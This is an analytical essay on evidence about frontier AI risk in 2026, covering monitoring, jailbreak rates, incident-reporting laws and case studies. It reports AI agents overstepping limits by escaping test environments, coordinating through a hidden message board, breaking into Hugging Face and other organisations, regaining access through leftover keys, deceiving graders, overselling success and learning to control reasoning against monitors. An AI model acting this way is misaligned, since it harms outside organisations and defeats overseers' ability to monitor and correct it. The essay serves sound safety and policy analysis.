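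Overseers might not have to match a model's ability if they restrict how much its actions can change. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes this approach, with the aim of providing formal guarantees for agents. It compares each action an agent might take with a baseline action, using the ratings of several imperfect overseers:

penalty = the sum, over all overseers, of |rating of the action − rating of the baseline|

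The method heavily penalizes an action that has a large effect on anything the overseers measure. It gives no penalty to an action that every overseer rates the same as the baseline, so it depends on at least one overseer who can tell a stronger model's harmful action from a harmless one.

### Safeguards from one release to the next

Real releases rarely provide a clean test, because developers change their safeguards along with their models. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set its filters to block a wider range of borderline requests, so a good result would not show that the earlier filters would have been enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as much harder to jailbreak (to get past its refusals) than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had also used new training techniques.

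The improvement did not continue. OpenAI reported "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which Zvi quotes, and said it had adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. Zvi thinks the adjustment only partly made up for the loss. Testing each release let OpenAI find and respond to the problem, as the step-by-step view would predict, but a gain in one release did not guarantee that the next would keep it.

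Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes independent figures. For chemical and biological misuse, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI released the first two models on the same day, and the stronger one, Astra, resisted slightly better. A more capable model is evidently not always easier to misuse. But these rates are per attempt. If attempts were independent, 50 of them at a 1.4% success rate would give about an even chance of at least one success. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

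Gray Swan's results on cheating are more informative for comparing generations, though cheating on ordinary tasks is a different problem from misuse. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, compared with 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. The trend is encouraging, but the models differ in more than their generation, and Google may have changed its training specifically to reduce cheating.

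Changes in testing methods make it harder to compare results over long periods. Gray Swan has introduced a second version of its prompt-injection benchmark, and scores from the first version may not be comparable with scores from the second. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores change from one day to the next, which it takes as evidence that developers alter safeguards after release. A draft industry scale for rating jailbreaks measures what an attacker gains beyond existing tools. Those tools improve, so a rating of zero in 2026 may not mean the same as a zero in 2028, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models, or to decide how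 much stronger they should become as capabilities increase.

When testers use identical conditions, differences between developers can be very large. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports tests of four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the group's attacks, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were broken for under $300 each. Every weakness the group found belonged to a known class of attack for which a defence already existed. Resistance to human attackers therefore currently seems to depend heavily on how many of the known defences a developer installs. This is a different problem from a stronger model defeating a safeguard itself.

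Safety training can also fail when a model is used in a new way. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on operating a computer through a graphical interface, it found kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that these included knowingly giving small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. The Decoder points out that the problem had persisted from Claude Opus 4.5, which gave similar results in the same environment. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in this setting. A developer who tested only text conversations could have found that the training worked on both models and missed the problem.

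The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether successive OpenAI models stayed within the authorised scope of a simulated hacking task. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness to attack, because a weaker model could attempt an attack and fail. Either way, a restriction that seemed adequate for GPT-5.5 was not adequate for Astra. The rate fell substantially when the researchers stated the scope more explicitly.

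### When a measure depends on a weakness

Reading a model's written reasoning is a useful safety measure only if the model cannot easily control what it writes there. In March 2026, OpenAI published tests of whether 13 models could control their reasoning, using over 13,000 tasks. The models were very bad at following even simple instructions about it. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) called the finding "A Win for Safety".

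OpenAI's later results were very different. On reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. In September, the company reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use Astra's reasoning (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). Zvi noted that GPT-6.2 Astra was even harder to monitor in some tests.

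The March result may have been accurate for the models OpenAI tested. But the measure depended on a weakness in those models, and within six months OpenAI had a model that had largely lost that weakness. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, had already co-authored a 2025 paper describing this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile". They were right, but developers can't tell from such a warning when they will need a replacement.

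Most of the evidence for the decline comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it is evidence of ability and not of a habit. OpenAI also found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. But the number of flags depends on how much misbehaviour the monitors notice:

flags = cases of misbehaviour × share that monitors notice

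If a model misbehaves 100 times and monitors detect 90% of cases, they raise 90 flags. If the detection rate falls to 45%, they raise only 45, even though the model behaves no better. Monitors can examine a model's actions as well as its reasoning, which limits how far detection falls. Astra may well be better aligned, but the fall in flags would be stronger evidence of this if OpenAI could show that its monitors detect Astra's misbehavior as reliably as they detected its predecessor's.

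OpenAI has since added probes of its models' internal activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test on records from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the test, the new system raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. The test was a fair check that the system catches a known failure, but OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards after the incident, knowing what had happened.

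A real case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But one success does not show how the system would perform against a stronger model trying to avoid detection. Probes may also depend on models being unable to readily control their internal activity. Researchers could measure that ability in each new model, as OpenAI did with control over written reasoning, to get some warning before the probes stop working.

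OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar approach to containment. Teams of the company's strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. If they fail despite their best efforts, this is good evidence that the containment holds against those models. A stronger successor can't join these tests until it exists, and by then the containment already has to hold against it. This is tolerable as long as people could reverse an escape, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people will lose that ability.

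OpenAI combines several layers of protection so that if one fails, the others can still work. If three layers each have a 10% chance of failing and their failures are independent, all three will fail together about once in 1,000 times. But if a single new ability would defeat all three, the chance that they all fail is still 10%. Tests on weaker models can show how often each layer fails, but they may reveal little about which layers would fail together in a model with that ability.

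## What incident reports can and cannot show

A real incident can reveal which layers of protection fail together, even if nobody thought to test that combination. But people can learn from an incident only after it has occurred and been noticed, recognised as reportable, and reported.

### From event to report

An event can drop out at any of the later stages, so

reports = events × share noticed × share of those recognised as reportable × share of those reported

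Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 events occur in a year and people notice 50 of them. They recognise 25 of those as reportable and report 20, or 40% of the events they noticed. The next year 200 events occur, but people notice only 40. If they again report 40% of the events they notice, they file 16 reports, a fifth fewer than the year before, even though the number of events has doubled.

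The share of incidents that people notice could fall because newer models are harder to monitor, or because people give agents more work and check less of it. We could not detect either change from the number of reports. If the 16 reports are genuine, at least 16 incidents occurred, but we can't tell from the reports how many occurred in total.

Increases in reported incidents are just as hard to interpret. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, collects users' posts on X about AI systems that appear to scheme or depart from instructions. It counted over 300 cases in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*. Models may have misbehaved more often, or people may have used agents more.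 Hugging Face also disclosed in mid-July that an AI agent had attacked it, and the publicity may have made users more likely to notice and post about odd behaviour.

Reports can arrive long after the event. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July, which the company disclosed twelve weeks later. It also includes apparent hacking attempts on a Canadian government website in May and June, which Transluce, an outside research group, reported to the government at the end of September. Counts for recent months are therefore likely to rise as more incidents are discovered, and a recent fall may only reflect delayed reporting.

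If two groups search for events separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way:

estimated events = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

Suppose a developer's monitors find 50 events and an outside group finds 20, including 10 that the monitors also found. The monitors caught half of the outside group's cases, so they probably caught about half of all events, which puts the estimated total at 100. This works only if the events that one group misses are no harder than average for the other to find. If a model hid its conduct well, both groups would miss it and the estimate would be too low.

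### What developers have to report

California's SB 53 makes some reports compulsory. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, who must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised modification or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury.
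2. Harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

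Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that is reportable without harm. The law excludes it if it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If a model deceived its developer during an evaluation of its hacking skills, the developer might still have to report it, because that evaluation was not designed to elicit deception. The other three kinds of incident have no exclusion for evaluations, but they all require harm.

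Many near misses therefore fall outside the law. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server, the developer would not have to report it as long as nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived the developer. The same is true of an agent that broke into another company's network and did only modest damage. Misleading a user or an outside evaluator would not meet the fourth definition, which requires deception of the developer.

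Lawmakers limited some categories of reportable incident to "those that actually result in harm" in response to opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). This spares developers from reporting many minor events, but it also excludes most of the events from which a government could learn before anyone is hurt.

The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Both periods begin at discovery, so no deadline applies to an incident that nobody notices. The reporting form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and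 whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also submit reports through the Cal OES portal that developers use.

The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Readers may learn how many incidents qualified but will probably learn little about how any one of them happened.

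The summary may leave out the best-known incident of 2026, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because it may not have been legally reportable. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. LawAI considers it "far from clear" whether the attack was reportable under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. The public learned the details because the companies involved chose to publish them.

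Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. Such monitoring could help developers notice a larger share of events, which a reporting duty alone does not do.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold for harm. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The model need not have escaped human control,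 but one of these harms must have occurred, so the definition excludes an escape that people stop in time.

The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, so it is debatable how far the reporting duty covers an unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory test. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying out its own weights, and requires a first report within five days. A developer that follows the code might have to report a break-in that injured nobody, but usually would not have to report a failed attempt.

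*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the code's third draft described a "root cause analysis" of each incident but did not explain how to do one or what information to use. California does not require a root cause analysis.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered some events without harm, such as the theft of a model's weights, if they demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm. Lawmakers later brought the act closer to SB 53 and adopted the term "critical safety incident". Harmless escapes and minor break-ins are therefore likely to fall outside New York's law too, so developers would report much the same events, but sooner.

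### METR's catalogue

Researchers who study near misses depend mostly on voluntary disclosures. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It began as part of a risk assessment METR carried out in February and March 2026.

METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. Agents that stayed within their task fall in the lowest tier, those that subverted routine security or monitoring fall higher, and those that resisted an active human investigation or an attempt to shut them down fall in the highest.

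Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the cases within each tier. It scores overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Using a model makes scoring consistent and cheap, but the model may misjudge a case when the published account is short, as many are.

METR initially counted 44 cases, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR also marks cases that came close to the severity needed to set up a minimal rogue deployment, meaning agents running without their developer's permission. It judges that the agents had shown abilities well short of those needed to keep such a deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down.

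No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from its records in any of the 44 cases. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them, if people had applied it. This is useful advice for the known cases but weak evidence about unknown ones, because an agent that did erase the evidence would probably not be in the catalogue. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or did not report.

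The cases come from three places:

| Source | Cases |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 |
| Public documents | 24 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the public cases, nearly half of the whole catalogue, and an OpenAI blog post supplied three. This is evidence that Anthropic published more usable detail, not that its models misbehaved more often. If a developer published and shared nothing, its models could appear in the catalogue only through METR's own tests.

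METR also selected the 18 cases from its evaluations. It had found more than 100 solutions that it considered cheating, and it included those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. It left out evaluations designed to elicit misaligned behaviour, so the remaining cases are more informative about what agents do unprompted, but many still come from tests.

METR says it adds new cases as it finds them, but its public catalogue still had 44 when The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* covered METR's proposals for better reporting. The total stayed the same through a period of serious new incidents, which reflects the time it takes to maintain a catalogue more than how agents behaved.

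A rate needs a second number:

rate = incidents ÷ opportunities for an incident

METR's catalogue can't show how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many agent sessions the 44 cases came from or what share of the incidents in those sessions METR heard about. If the cases came from 1,000 sessions, agents would be very unreliable. If they came from ten million, known incidents would be rare, but incidents METR never heard about might still be common.

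*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used automated judges to examine 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents, rather than starting from reported incidents. The transcripts came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from the researchers' own organisation. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, or about 19,000 per million, the agent severely weakened monitoring or review without permission. In 1.8%, it severely oversold its success, for instance by declaring an unfinished task done.

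Anyone could repeat this measurement on a later model and compare the results, as long as the judges and the kind of work stayed the same. But the measurement includes only misbehaviour that a judge can recognise in a transcript, and people who share their coding sessions may not be typical users. It is also better suited to common failures than to rare, severe ones. METR's catalogue is more useful for those, because one well-documented case can reveal a new kind of danger even if nobody knows how often it occurs.

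Very large incident totals can be hard to interpret. Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents, many of them undisclosed. According to Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents*, these ranged from ordinary internal red-teaming to cases in which agents got past real safety measures. Without a common definition of an incident, nobody can tell how many of these would belong in METR's catalogue, or whether next year's total shows an improvement or a decline.

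### What made near misses useful in aviation

The strongest argument for collecting reports of near misses comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood their approach clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

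Two years later, the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports of errors and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA's staff remove names, look for hazards and publish the reports in a searchable database. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, unless it involved a crime or an accident. This gives people a reason to report their mistakes.

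Even so, NASA warns against using the number of reports to measure how often something happens. Reporting is voluntary, so NASA treats the number as a minimum. People in aviation learn from the accounts themselves, which explain how a competent crew misread an instruction and what kept the mistake from causing a crash.

SB 53 offers confidentiality, but it does not waive penalties for developers who describe a near miss, and other developers will see only combined information. If one company's agents found a way out of a common type of test environment, its competitors could be in TWA's position, using the same environment without knowing about the fault.

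AI incident reports also tend to lack the details that explain an event. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that voluntary databases usually omit sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically, and wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. These experts could run the models involved and examine their training data. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the outside report on the Hugging Face attack, asked for investigators to have the same access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and control over what they publish.

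In one respect, AI developers could learn from near misses even faster than airlines. Thousands of copies of a model run at once, and because they are more alike than any two pilots, a fault in one is probably present in all of them. A developer can often rerun the same situation many times to see what triggers the fault. Airlines can interview pilots after a near miss, but they can't repeat the same flight with the same crew.

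The comparison with aviation is weaker when a model conceals what it did. A pilot who reports a mistake knows about it and usually wants to avoid repeating it. Someone investigating an agent may have only its actions and written reasoning, which may not reveal why it acted. If the agent intended the result, the event was not a mistake on its part, and its own report could be part of the deception.

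### What Texas City's injury rate left out

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. Operators restarting a processing unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which overflowed into a vent stack open to the air, and the vapour ignited.

Before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, BP tracked safety there largely through personal-injury rates, which mostly reflect accidents such as falls, cuts and strains. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that the low injury rate had given BP a misleading picture of the risk of a major accident. Better handrails and protective clothing can reduce everyday injuries, but they don't reduce the risk of overfilling a tower, which led to the explosion.

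Other small failures at the refinery did share causes with the explosion. The tower's liquid level had often risen too high during earlier restarts, and flammable vapour had escaped from the same stack at least eight times between 1994 and 2004. BP had not investigated these near misses effectively, and it gave too much weight to its reassuring injury rate.

A small failure is informative about a large one when both begin in the same way and something stops the small one earlier. The United crew and the TWA crew misunderstood the same kind of clearance, but one of them missed the mountain. Near misses of this sort are related to disasters by

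expected disasters = near misses × chance that the last protection fails

Near misses can become less frequent even as the risk of disaster rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 near misses a year and the last protection fails in one in 10,000 of them. The expected number of disasters is then 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. If near misses fall by half but the last protection becomes ten times as likely to fail, the expected number rises fivefold to 0.5 a year, or one every two years.

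In aviation, the last protection against an accident might be a second pilot or a ground-proximity alarm. These protections change slowly enough that a long record of near misses remains useful. In AI, the last protection has sometimes been the model's own limits, such as its inability to keep running after people try to shut it down. A new model can lack those limits, so past near misses may still show how an escape begins, but not how likely people are to stop the next one.

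Whether AI resembles aviation or Texas City therefore depends on the type of failure. Critics quoted by the Associated Press attribute many of the 2026 incidents to lapses in the companies' own security. If an agent reaches the internet through a badly configured test environment, a far more capable model could use the same opening, so closing it helps prevent both harmless and disastrous escapes. Similarly, if training rewards agents for finishing tasks by forbidden means, cheating on a coding task could share a cause with more serious misconduct.

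When a chatbot gives a few users wrong answers about their holiday bookings, we learn very little about whether a more capable system would try to take over a data centre. If developers combined both kinds of event in a single incident rate, they could greatly lower that rate by fixing the booking errors. Even a rate limited to agents' misconduct could mislead if training removed the clumsy misbehaviour that people notice but left concealed misbehaviour in place.

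After Texas City, the US oil industry began to measure these risks separately from personal injuries. Its standard, which the American Petroleum Institute first published in 2010, has four tiers. The top two count releases of dangerous material, by severity. The third counts occasions when a safety system had to act or equipment exceeded its safe limits, and the fourth tracks routine work, such as overdue inspections. AI developers could keep similar records of how far each event progressed, which protections failed and which one stopped it. METR's tiers are a step in this direction because they rate a case by the oversight needed to stop it rather than by the damage it did.

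Records of near misses would be most reliable for failures that nobody is trying to hide, because a scheming model that evaded every safeguard would leave no near miss to record.

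## What published reports said before the incidents of mid-2026

Some dangers can be judged before an incident reveals them. By June 2026, evaluators and developers had published several assessments of what AI agents might do inside the companies that build them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic found that its own models had broken into three other organisations. We can compare the assessments with these events and ask how much of each outsiders can verify.

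### What was on record by June

The most thorough assessment was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment without people knowing, and sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

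METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. They could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June found that, where progress was easy to check, agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. It also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

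To test opportunity, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and acted as a hostile model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, the equivalent of a model's written reasoning. METR therefore thought the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat.

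Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covered the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff used. One of its four subjects was sabotage, in which a model uses its position inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a future catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible". It did not believe that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, had dangerous goals or was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. Anthropic said it would be more worried if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do.

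METR had already disputed another of the ratings, Anthropic's "very low" for the risk from automated research and development. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

In April, Anthropic assessed a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not consider these errors a significant danger with that model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

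Reports on individual models contained smaller signs. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic as having observed "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" (digital keys to accounts or services) when its staff tried out Opus 4.6. In late June, METR reported how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. A careful reader could therefore have known before July that agents sometimes took credentials they had not been given, cheated when they were stuck, and tried to conceal it.

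### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI published its own account, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August. It begins on 8 May, when an agent in training needed files from the internet that it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get them through an internal server that supplied software packages, but it left a file on the server. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note there asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board.

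By 26 May, agents had used information from the message board to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed around that time. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test and the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

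On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server. OpenAI investigated and found that the agents had taken over the server. It took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

Agents had a new board working the next day, and soon found another way onto the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

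Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate agents that had gained control of parts of its own research systems. On 20 July it found stolen Hugging Face credentials during that investigation, some of which Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were involved.

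### Breaches found in old logs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into a real organisation, and four of those six runs affected the same organisation.

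The models were taking capture-the-flag exercises, in which they have to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the environment, the models did have internet access, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

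The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.
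- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it realised that the target was real, it stopped.

In these incidents, believing they were being tested made the models more dangerous, because the exercise required an attack that would be wrong in the real world. Evaluators usually worry about the opposite effect, that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Training that makes a model quicker to suspect a test could therefore make accidents like these more likely. The most recent model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three incidents with different scenarios.

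OpenAI's agents did not have the same excuse, since Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) therefore calls their actions misaligned, whereas Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure. Anthropic's description fits the research model reasonably well, but Opus 4.7 less well.

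According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, the UK's AI Security Institute revealed on 4 August that agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a government hacking test. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person who maintained it.

| Event | When it happened | Who noticed | When the developer knew | When the public learned |
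|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet during training | By 26 May | A team at OpenAI | Around 26 May | By 26 August |
| OpenAI's agents take over an internal server | 26 June to 4 July | OpenAI's monitoring tools | In part on 27 June, more fully on 5 July | By 26 August |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
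| OpenAI's agents gain control of parts of its research systems | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tools | 19 July | By 26 August |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, in old logs | 23 to 24 July | 30 July |

Most of the delay in disclosing the break-ins came before the developers knew about them. OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in and another day to disclose this. Anthropic took at least twelve weeks to find its earliest case, then six days to publish all three. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would have done little to shorten either delay. By contrast, some people at OpenAI knew about the events of May for up to three months before the public did.

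Anthropic's breaches would also have been hard to find with spot checks. Someone who read a random 1,000 of the 141,006 logs would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything themselves.

### What the reports foresaw

In May, METR described agents that overstep their limits to finish hard tasks, which is largely what happened in July. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task there as a solved one.

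METR had also judged agents to be poor at stealth and at anticipating an opponent. The July agents brought down a server and set off several alarms. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained improperly, so they put enormous effort into deceiving it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could simply have submitted the answers.

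METR's prediction that agents could not withstand a determined shutdown is harder to assess, but OpenAI's response supports it. After OpenAI understood what was happening, it removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models within three days. It later found one more version and shut that down too.

But the earlier clean-up, on 5 and 6 July, did not last. Some of the agents that built the second message board were based on a model trained while the first board existed. On 19 July, agents based on a different model regained administrator access using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. Later agents could inherit what earlier ones had learned or left, so no group of agents had to survive the clean-up. METR's idea of robustness concerns whether a deployment can keep running, so it does not fully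 cover this kind of inheritance.

The attack was also not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself and knew they were running, even though it did not know what they were doing.

### What they missed

The reports' most important omission was the test environment. Developers switch off some safeguards when they measure dangerous abilities, to see what a model can do without them. Both companies stress that the safeguards on their released products would have blocked or flagged much of this behaviour. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software in its coding product could reduce the models' attacks on outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier rate. This finding is useful to customers, but it also means that good results from a released product are weak evidence of how the same model will behave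 in a hacking test.

Anthropic's February report listed eight ways sabotage might lead to catastrophe, including a model copying itself out of the company. None involved a model breaking into an unrelated company while trying to pass a test. The omission is understandable because the report was about catastrophes and the damage in July was modest.

Reports on released models could not have covered the research model to which OpenAI attributes most of the attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. OpenAI had trained this model for persistence and for working with other agents. METR's approach of assessing a whole company is better suited to such models, but its evidence dated from 16 February to 16 March. OpenAI's agents had already been leaving one another notes for a week when METR published its findings.

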